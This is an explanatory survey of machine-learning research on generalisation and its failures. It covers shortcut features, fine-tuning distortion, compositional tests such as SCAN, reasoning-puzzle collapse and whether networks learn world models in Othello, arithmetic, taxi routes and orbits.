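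Kirichenko and colleagues reported that this procedure rivalled methods that use group labels throughout training. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, the new layer has 4,098 parameters, compared with about 23.5 million in the frozen layers. For Waterbirds, the frozen layers must therefore already have encoded most of the information needed to identify the bird in a form that a linear classifier could read, but the original last layer underused it.

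These results don't show that networks learn the intended feature whenever they learn a shortcut. The networks in these experiments were usually pretrained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, so they may have learned the bird feature before the shortcut. Retraining the last layer can't add missing features, such as those for telling dogs from cats, which Li and colleagues' network had no reason to learn. It also doesn't show whether a network encodes the bird in one variable or in many partial ones (a fractured representation). Finally, retraining requires labelled examples of the rare groups, so someone must already know the shortcut.

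Vision-language models also seem to leave information unused. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the image-processing part of the model passes on both shape and texture, and that the language part then tends to suppress one of them. By changing only the wording of the prompt, they moved shape bias between 49% and 72% without much effect on accuracy. Prompts asking for texture were often more effective at steering the bias than prompts asking for shape.

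### Training shortcuts away

Group-robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.05 on the two common groups in Waterbirds, 2 on landbirds on water and 3 on waterbirds on land. Its average loss is only 0.16, so ordinary training has little loss left to reduce. Training on the worst-group loss would focus on the 56 images of waterbirds on land. But a large network can memorise 56 images, which brings its training loss near zero in every group. The method therefore needs a way to limit memorisation, such as stopping early or penalising large weights.

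Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no labels for the shortcut but requires data from several environments. It looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Suppose stain colour matches the diagnosis on 90% of slides from one hospital and 80% from another, while cell shape matches on 75% in both. The best weight for a feature that matches with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). For stain colour, this weight is 2.2 in the first hospital and 1.4 in the second, but for cell shape it is 1.1 in both, so the method should keep cell shape.

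Ordinary training would produce a network that relies on the stain, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time if the hospitals supply equal numbers of slides. But if the stain had matched the label on 90% of slides at both hospitals, invariant risk minimisation would not have excluded it either, because its correlation with the label would have been the same at each.

These methods are well motivated, but their record on ordinary test sets is weak. DomainBed, a test suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), trains networks on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and tests them on an unseen one. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) recount in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that plain training on the pooled data could outperform most earlier methods and was easier to tune. This is evidence against the claimed gains, but it doesn't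 show that plain training avoids shortcuts, since, as Salaudeen and colleagues argued, many OOD datasets don't penalise a network for relying on them.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Most recent methods for such tests start from a pretrained model like CLIP, so fine-tuning can also lose features the model already had. Kumar and colleagues explained how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). A very small network is enough to show the mechanism.

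Suppose the network has one feature, and its output is that feature times a last-layer weight v. Pretraining has given photographs and sketches of an object the same feature value, 1, and the correct output for both is 2. The user fine-tunes on photographs only, with a new last layer that starts at v = 0. Small gradient steps on the squared error change both v and the feature value for photographs, a, while keeping v² − a² at −1. Training stops when v · a = 2, at about v = 1.25 and a = 1.60.

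The output for photographs is now correct. But the data contained no sketches, so their feature value is still 1 and their output is 1.25 instead of 2. If the user had trained only the last layer, v would have reached 2 and both outputs would be right. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggested training the last layer first and then the whole network. In this example, the second stage changes nothing because the first leaves no error to correct.

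Another remedy is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Suppose the original model scores the right class 3 points above the best wrong class for a sketch, but 0.5 points below it for a photograph. After fine-tuning, these margins are −1 and +4. If the two sets of weights are close enough for outputs to change roughly linearly between them, the averaged network has margins of about +1 and +1.75 and classifies both images correctly. This condition often holds for a model and its fine-tuned version, but usually not for two networks trained from different random starts.

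Teterwak and colleagues compared such methods on DomainBed's datasets, starting from an openly available version of CLIP. They also split the test images by alignment, which is the similarity between the original model's embedding of an image and its embedding of a caption with the correct label.

| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
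| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 66.3% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| Averaging weights during training | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood, which averages with the original weights | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Plain fine-tuning left the model six points worse than no fine-tuning, as expected if fine-tuning damages useful features. Training the last layer first recovered little of that drop, while the averaging methods did much better. CLIPood also uses a special loss function that relies on the original model's text encoder, so its result can't be attributed to averaging alone.

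Alignment before fine-tuning strongly predicted accuracy afterwards, while similarity to the nearest of 400 million pretraining images predicted it only weakly. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly use what the model learned in pretraining and add few new general features.

The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. Poorly aligned images are, by definition, those that the original model matches poorly to the correct label, and often the object is small. Even a network trained on the test domain is less accurate on them, scoring 75.8% compared with 91.0% on well-aligned images. The fairer measure is CLIPood's shortfall from that network, which is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of the difference comes from one dataset of camera-trap photographs, without which the shortfalls are 0.4 and 7.6 points. Fine-tuning did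 help where pretraining was weak, since CLIPood gained 9.0 points over the original model on poorly aligned images and 5.7 on well-aligned ones.

### Predicting failure from the shape of representations

If training can discard useful features, measurements on familiar data might reveal the loss before anyone tests the network elsewhere. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat the representations of all images in a class as a cloud of points. They then ask how many dimensions a random projection of the clouds must keep for a flat boundary to have an even chance of separating them. For P clouds, this number is

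N = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)]

D is the effective dimension of the clouds, and R is their spread relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. Ψ, the utility, is between 0 and 1 and falls when the network compresses the clouds more than separating them requires. For two clouds with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 5 reduces N from about 11 to 5.6. Lower-dimensional clouds make the known classes easier to separate, but the lost dimensions may contain differences that another task needs.

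Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with many different settings, then trained a linear probe on each network's representations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with a higher effective dimension on CIFAR-10 did better on CIFAR-100. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.95 in the five architectures plotted on their conference poster. In-distribution accuracy predicted performance on CIFAR-100 much less reliably.

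They also tested the measure on public ImageNet models that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. For each model, they predicted that the set with higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). They report that predictions based on ImageNet accuracy were right 37% of the time.

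Always choosing the older weights, without measuring any geometry, would have achieved most of this success. By the models' published scores, that rule would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The measure favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 models, and its advantage over the rule comes entirely from the one model where it favoured the newer weights. The measure also did poorly on the two largest vision transformers, with 1 and 4 correct predictions out of 9.

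These tests cover only image classifiers, and because the new datasets have new classes, they measure whether features transfer to another task more than brittleness. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes and corrupted the images instead, ID accuracy was the best predictor. They interpret low dimension and utility as signs that a network relies on a small set of features, as it would with a shortcut, but in their poster they leave a rigorous link to future work. A direct test would be to measure the clouds of networks trained on Waterbirds and check whether those measurements predict accuracy on waterbirds over land.

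## Can networks combine familiar parts in new ways?

Networks can combine familiar parts in new ways if their training included many similar combinations or gave them practice at that kind of novelty. They do much worse when they have never seen a word combined with others, or when a problem is longer than any in training. Researchers usually study this ability, called compositional generalisation, with artificial data so that they can control exactly which combinations a network trains on.

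### Commands with a new verb

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions it calls for. The command "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" means LTURN LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then output the actions one at a time. The table shows the best score any of their architectures reached.

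| Test | Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "turn left" alone, and every command without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "jump" alone, and every command without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

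On the random test, one network still scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. But a random split leaves few parts of the test commands unfamiliar. Even when the training set contained only 2% of the commands, every simple phrase in the test commands appeared in it, eight times on average.

The two new verbs gave opposite results because the networks had often produced LTURN in the middle of a sequence, in answers to commands such as "walk left", but had only ever produced JUMP by itself. The networks' representations reflected this difference and did not encode "jump" as the same kind of word as the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", while the closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

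The training data fit a general rule, that "twice" repeats whatever command comes before it, as well as they fit a narrow one, that "twice" repeats only "walk", "run", "look" and the turns. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the networks had little evidence for the general rule, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had found the general rule would presumably need only one or two examples.

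Later studies mostly confirmed these results. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up that tested a network on new arrangements of words it had already learned in combination, and another in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. Even a high score on SCAN would not prove that a network can combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni warn that special-purpose fixes might solve SCAN without helping elsewhere, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

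### Practising on thousands of small languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) showed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard network can pass the "jump" test if it is trained for this skill. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "fep" means "three times", so "dax fep" calls for three red circles. The network receives 14 examples and must then answer new queries such as "wif fep". Because the meanings change in every episode, the network has to learn how to work them out from examples and combine them, rather than memorise them.

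Lake and Baroni gave 25 people and the network the same test, in a language the network had not trained on. People gave exactly the right answer in 80.7% of cases. The network did so in 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers from its output probabilities, and in 100% when they took its most probable answers. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

The network also made some human-like mistakes, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed typical human errors into the training answers, at about the rate people make them. A hand-written model that combined the correct rules with the same human biases predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

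For SCAN, the training episodes swapped the meanings of words of the same type, so that "walk" might mean JUMP in one episode and LOOK in the next. The error rate on combinations with "jump" fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. On COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical form, the error rate for new words fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS.

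Lake and Baroni largely agree that this network handles only the kinds of novelty it has practised. They conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the queries differ from the examples within the episode. They also had to know which words were of the same type before they could swap them. However, they report that the network could infer some rules that had not occurred in any training episode. People also spend years practising language, mathematics and logic. The experiment refutes the long-standing philosophical claim that a standard network cannot learn to combine words systematically, but it does not show that ordinary training produces this skill.

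### Worked examples or trial and error?

If practice matters this much, how developers train language models after pretraining may matter too. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A popular view is that models memorise under supervised fine-tuning but generalise under reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces this view to experiments on synthetic tasks by Chu and colleagues in 2025.

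A model trained on a card game in which the jack always counts as 10 could ignore the instruction that gives the jack's value and make no mistakes in training. It might then fail when the test instructions say that the jack counts as 11. Reinforcement learning does not remove this shortcut, but it may do less damage than supervised fine-tuning to a skill the model already had, such as reading the instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites analyses which found that models stay closer to their original state under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

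Later work suggests that much of the difference came from the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that plain supervised fine-tuning generalises as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the training data are suitable. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the amount and source of training data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. A reinforcement learning run that makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems and gets half of them right has 80,000 correct solutions to learn from, while fine-tuning on one solution per problem has 10,000. Hou and colleagues found that matching the number of correct solutions greatly improved supervised fine-tuning. Matching the total number of attempts made it generalise as well as reinforcement learning, and adding a careful mixture of data sources made it generalise better.

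Chu and colleagues also trained their models without long chains of thought, according to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, and many other comparisons measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it gained new ones. Chu and colleagues' result is therefore better read as a finding about particular training sets than as a general difference between the two methods. The evidence on data coverage is also mixed. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites some work in which models with enough coverage succeeded on unseen combinations of tasks, and other work in which coverage alone was not always sufficient.

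### Longer problems than in training

Models that solve short problems often fail on longer ones of the same kind. The DataAlchemy models, for example, could handle only strings of four letters. A transformer processes all the symbols in a problem at once, so it needs a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks where each symbol stands. If a model learns separate numbers for each position and trains only on short addition problems, the numbers for the later positions in longer problems are never trained.

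A network that encodes the distance between symbols instead of their absolute positions can still fail on longer sums. In 347 + 285, each digit of the second number comes four symbols after the matching digit of the first, counting the plus sign. The network could learn to add each digit of the first number to the one four symbols later, which works for any two three-digit numbers but fails for six-digit numbers, where the distance is seven. If the encoding gave both units digits the same mark, both tens digits the next, and so on, the network could easily learn the better rule of adding digits with the same mark. It would still need training on the marks for higher places.

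The network must also be able to carry out a method that works at any length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it uses one layer to pass a carry from each column to the next, a 12-layer network can't carry a 1 through a row of twenty nines. But another method doesn't need a layer for each column. The carry into a column is 1 exactly when the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9 has a sum of 10 or more. Attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up information at other positions, can in principle find that column however far away it is. The network can also write the answer from right to left, so that each new digit depends only on two digits and the last carry. Training on short sums alone doesn't determine whether a network learns a limited method or a general one.

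In Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiments, their transformer got every long SCAN sequence wrong but did much better in the invented languages. When the correct answer there was longer than any in the examples, the model got it right 77.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people. Position encodings probably explain part of the difference between the two tests. Answers in the training episodes had up to eight symbols, so an answer could be longer than the examples in its own episode without using unfamiliar positions. In the SCAN test, training sequences had at most 22 actions and test sequences had at least 24.

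Networks can also fail by ending their output at the wrong point. In the original SCAN study, the recurrent network that did best on long sequences often stopped too early. Its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when the researchers forced it to produce the correct number of actions, so early stopping explained only some of its errors.

### Puzzles of growing size

Many researchers test large language models by making a familiar puzzle larger. *OMEGA*, a mathematics test by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three types of generalisation. Exploratory generalisation means solving harder problems of a known type, compositional generalisation means combining separate skills, and transformative generalisation means solving problems that require an unfamiliar strategy. Larger puzzles mainly test the exploratory type.

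The best-known study of this kind is by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of n pieces must change places by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
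- In River Crossing, n actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had room for more. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

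Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. The first version of the study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the full list of moves is too long. At about 10 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per move, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens, and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, several models wrote correct ones. Lawsen acknowledges that this trial was small, and the models may have recalled a program, since many for Tower of Hanoi are on the web.

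Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 discs, but most of the collapse remained. A tower of eight discs takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is far below the limit. The first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that only stopped early would have produced an incomplete list, not an illegal move. Models also mostly failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

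Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for Tower of Hanoi solutions only a few moves at a time, but the model still failed at around eight discs. It did well on solvable River Crossing puzzles, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. These results show that needing a long answer isn't enough to make a model fail and that larger puzzles aren't always harder.

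### Does a sudden collapse show a lack of reasoning?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report similar collapses on nine puzzles for newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They hypothesise that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while a sudden collapse indicates pattern matching. But a formula in their paper predicts a sudden collapse for both kinds of model. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle of L moves with probability pᴸ. The table applies this formula to Tower of Hanoi.

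| Discs | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost never | 2% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so accuracy collapses within a few discs even though the model is equally reliable on every move. Lawsen traces this kind of argument to *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri and colleagues studied tasks such as multi-digit multiplication. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 products of single digits, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. A model that gets 99% of these products right would get all 25 right 78% of the time and all 100 right 37% of the time. This is a sound explanation of why models from 2023 could manage short multiplications and not long ones, but it sets no fixed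 limit, because a small improvement in accuracy on each step greatly extends the length a model can handle.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested whether small errors can explain the puzzle results. Models had to write the first moves for a tower of ten discs, with the labels shuffled to rule out a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that a failure of reasoning did not cause the decline.

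But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. If that means 98%, the same error rate per move would let it solve the eight-disc puzzle about 85% of the time, but its accuracy there was close to zero. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, perhaps because it lost track of where the discs were. The format in *LEAD* (2026) can test this, because the model writes down the new state after each move. Researchers can then tell whether it chose a wrong move or misrecorded the result of a correct one.

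### Models from 2026, with and without tools

If unreliable execution is the main problem, letting a model run code should solve it. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* with a puzzle about a hidden formula that adds up many terms. Each term is 1 if three particular bits out of twelve are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum is 1 if an odd number of terms are 1, and 0 if the number is even.

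The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows of data, and must find the next term. Suppose the known terms that apply to a row have the values 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 0 modulo 2. If the row's answer is 1, the new term must be 1, so all three of its bits are 1 in that row. Comparing enough rows leaves only one of the 220 possible sets of three bits. The method is the same for any g, but the work increases as g grows. The table shows correct answers for two leading models.

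| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code at 255 terms were server errors. Without code, both models were close to chance at that size.

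Running the code was essential. In a further test, two smaller Qwen3 models solved one step with code and then had to solve the next without it. They could still see the successful program and its output, and could revise their answers three times, but they stayed at about chance because they could not reliably carry out the method in text.

Koplow and colleagues describe the collapse as a failure of out-of-distribution reasoning. The formulas are random, so any particular one is almost certainly new to the model. But a puzzle with 255 known terms also requires about 4,000 small evaluations, since about half of the terms apply to each of the 32 rows. A person working by hand would probably make mistakes too. The drop in performance from 15 to 255 terms is therefore clearer evidence of difficulty with long calculations in text than of an inability to combine familiar steps.

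Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools because they thought tools would hide whether a model understands a problem, as integration software would hide a student's understanding in a mathematics exam. This objection is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where a model can reproduce a well-known program. It is weaker for the hidden formulas, because a model has to work out what an unfamiliar problem requires before it can write a program to solve it. The scores with code are also the relevant ones for someone who wants correct answers and whose system can run code.

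## Does a network that predicts well have a general model of its subject?

A network can predict well without having a general model of its subject. A world model is an internal encoding of the states and rules that generate the data. Some small networks trained on board games and arithmetic have learned such encodings. Other networks have predicted taxi routes or planetary orbits almost perfectly and then failed on closely related tasks.

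### An encoding of the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the rules, the colours or how the squares are arranged. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They trained a second network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

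To find out whether the network encoded the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe reading the seventh layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2% of squares with a network that had random weights, so most of the information came from training. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%.

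Linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the squares by disc colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found a linear encoding of whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Suppose the network stores +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. Then +1 means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so no single weighted sum can recover the colour on both players' turns.

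The encoding appears in more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision.

### What a probe shows and what an intervention adds

A probe shows what can be read from the activations, but how impressive its score is depends on how much the input already gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to compare each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs alone can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

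share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, then changed the balance between two sources of noise. The probe's R² for one important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them before the shift and 82% after it. The new data contained less information about the quantity, and the network still encoded most of that information. Someone who looked only at the raw scores would have concluded that the representation had broken down. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello, and concluded that the input text largely explains some of their results but not others.

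Even a high score against a sensible floor leaves open whether the network uses the information. An intervention tests this by changing the encoding and observing the output. Li and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. They used the probe to read the board from the activations, for example with a white disc on square E6.
2. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe read a black disc on E6 and the same contents as before everywhere else.
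3. They let the network continue its computation, repeating the edit in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore some of the original information.
4. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

The predictions changed to match the edited board, which is evidence that the network uses this encoding to choose moves. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), adding a vector to the activations is enough to make such an edit with the linear encoding. The paper extends the method to networks trained on several conflicting sets of rules.

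An intervention on single squares does not show that the network always relies on the encoding. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares three sets of moves in each position of a board game: the legal moves, the moves that would be legal on the board a probe reads out, and the moves the network treats as legal. Agreement between two sets is the number of moves they share divided by the number of distinct moves across both. Two sets of ten moves with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. Across 15,000 new games, the moves legal on the probe's board agreed significantly less with the moves the networks treated as legal than with the moves that were actually legal. The probes therefore recovered the board better than the networks used it.

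### An exact algorithm for addition

Researchers have worked out nearly the whole computation a network uses for one simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means the count returns to 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted all of these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

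The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It turns each number a into an angle w·a and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score close to

cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + cos(w₅(a + b − c))

The five frequencies are w = 2πk/113, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores a total of 5, because every cosine is 1. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But the same answer scores about −0.99 with k = 35 and −0.42 with k = 52, so its total over all five frequencies is only about 1.4.

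Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's final scores with the best-fitting formula of this kind, the predictions became slightly more accurate, with the loss on test pairs falling from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Ordinary training can therefore produce one procedure that covers every case in its domain. But the training pairs were a large random sample of a small, closed domain, and the test pairs came from the same distribution. The network has no way to add modulo 100 or accept the number 150, so its success is not evidence of robustness to a distribution shift. The result also depended on the training method, because grokking did not occur without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The architecture matters too. *Towards Empirical Interpretation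 of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn an algorithm that doesn't use these identities. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in a network that answers such sums by generating images.

### Taxi routes with forced detours

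Keyon Vafa and several co-authors gave a well-known example of networks that predict well without a general model of their subject in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Given a start and a destination, the networks almost always proposed legal turns and produced valid routes. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current position from their activations.

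The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. A driver with a map would still have found a route to the destination, but networks trained on shortest routes often failed to. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, and it contained many streets that couldn't exist, such as ones that pass over other streets.

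A shortest route never contains a detour, so a detour put the network in a situation its training data did not cover. Networks trained on random walks through the city recovered much more often, which fits this explanation. Two routes that end at the same intersection should also permit the same onward turns, since only the taxi's current position matters. But the networks often accepted a turn after one route and rejected it after the other. They had learned which turns usually follow which others, accurately enough for ordinary trips.

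### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test that does not examine activations or a single task. Limited data always leave several functions open, and the kinds that a learner tends to choose are its inductive bias. If a pretrained network has a certain world model, a little further training on a new task should lead it to functions of that model's states. The test has these steps:

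1. Choose a world model, which assigns each input x a state φ(x). For Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board.
2. Make a small dataset that is consistent with it. Each state gets the label 0 or 1 by a coin flip, and every input in that state has that label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset and record its predictions on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new coin flips. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
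5. Measure how often the predictions for two inputs agree, separately for pairs in the same state and pairs in different states.

If m_D(x) is the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB is high when the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB is high when it distinguishes between inputs in different states. Neither metric measures the network's accuracy.

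A counter starts at position 1 and can move right to position 2, move back left, or stay. The table shows four inputs and the predictions of three imaginary networks. Each has just trained on two examples, "stay" with the label 0 and "right, stay" with the label 1.

| Input | Position | Network that uses position | Constant network | Network that uses length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
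| Right, left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The constant network predicts 0 whatever the labels are, so its predictions for any two inputs agree. Its R-IB is a perfect 1 because this includes inputs in the same position, and its D-IB is 1 − 1 = 0 because it also includes inputs in different positions. R-IB alone would not show that the network is useless.

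The network that uses position also has an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, because the two coin flips give both positions the same label half the time. The network that uses length fits its training examples equally well, but it has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. These two scores are calculated over all four possible labellings and count only pairs of different inputs. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores in their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

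### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The main experiment tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse. Newton's laws explain the ellipse and also cover questions about forces that Kepler's laws don't. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

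For continuous quantities, the probe compares the network with an oracle given the true positions, velocities and masses. When the oracle makes similar predictions for two orbits, the fine-tuned network should too. It often didn't, and it made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. The predicted arrows were poor, even though the correct ones all point at the sun. They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, including

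F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples when it was run on the predictions of a simple oracle, which averaged the forces at the two most similar known states.

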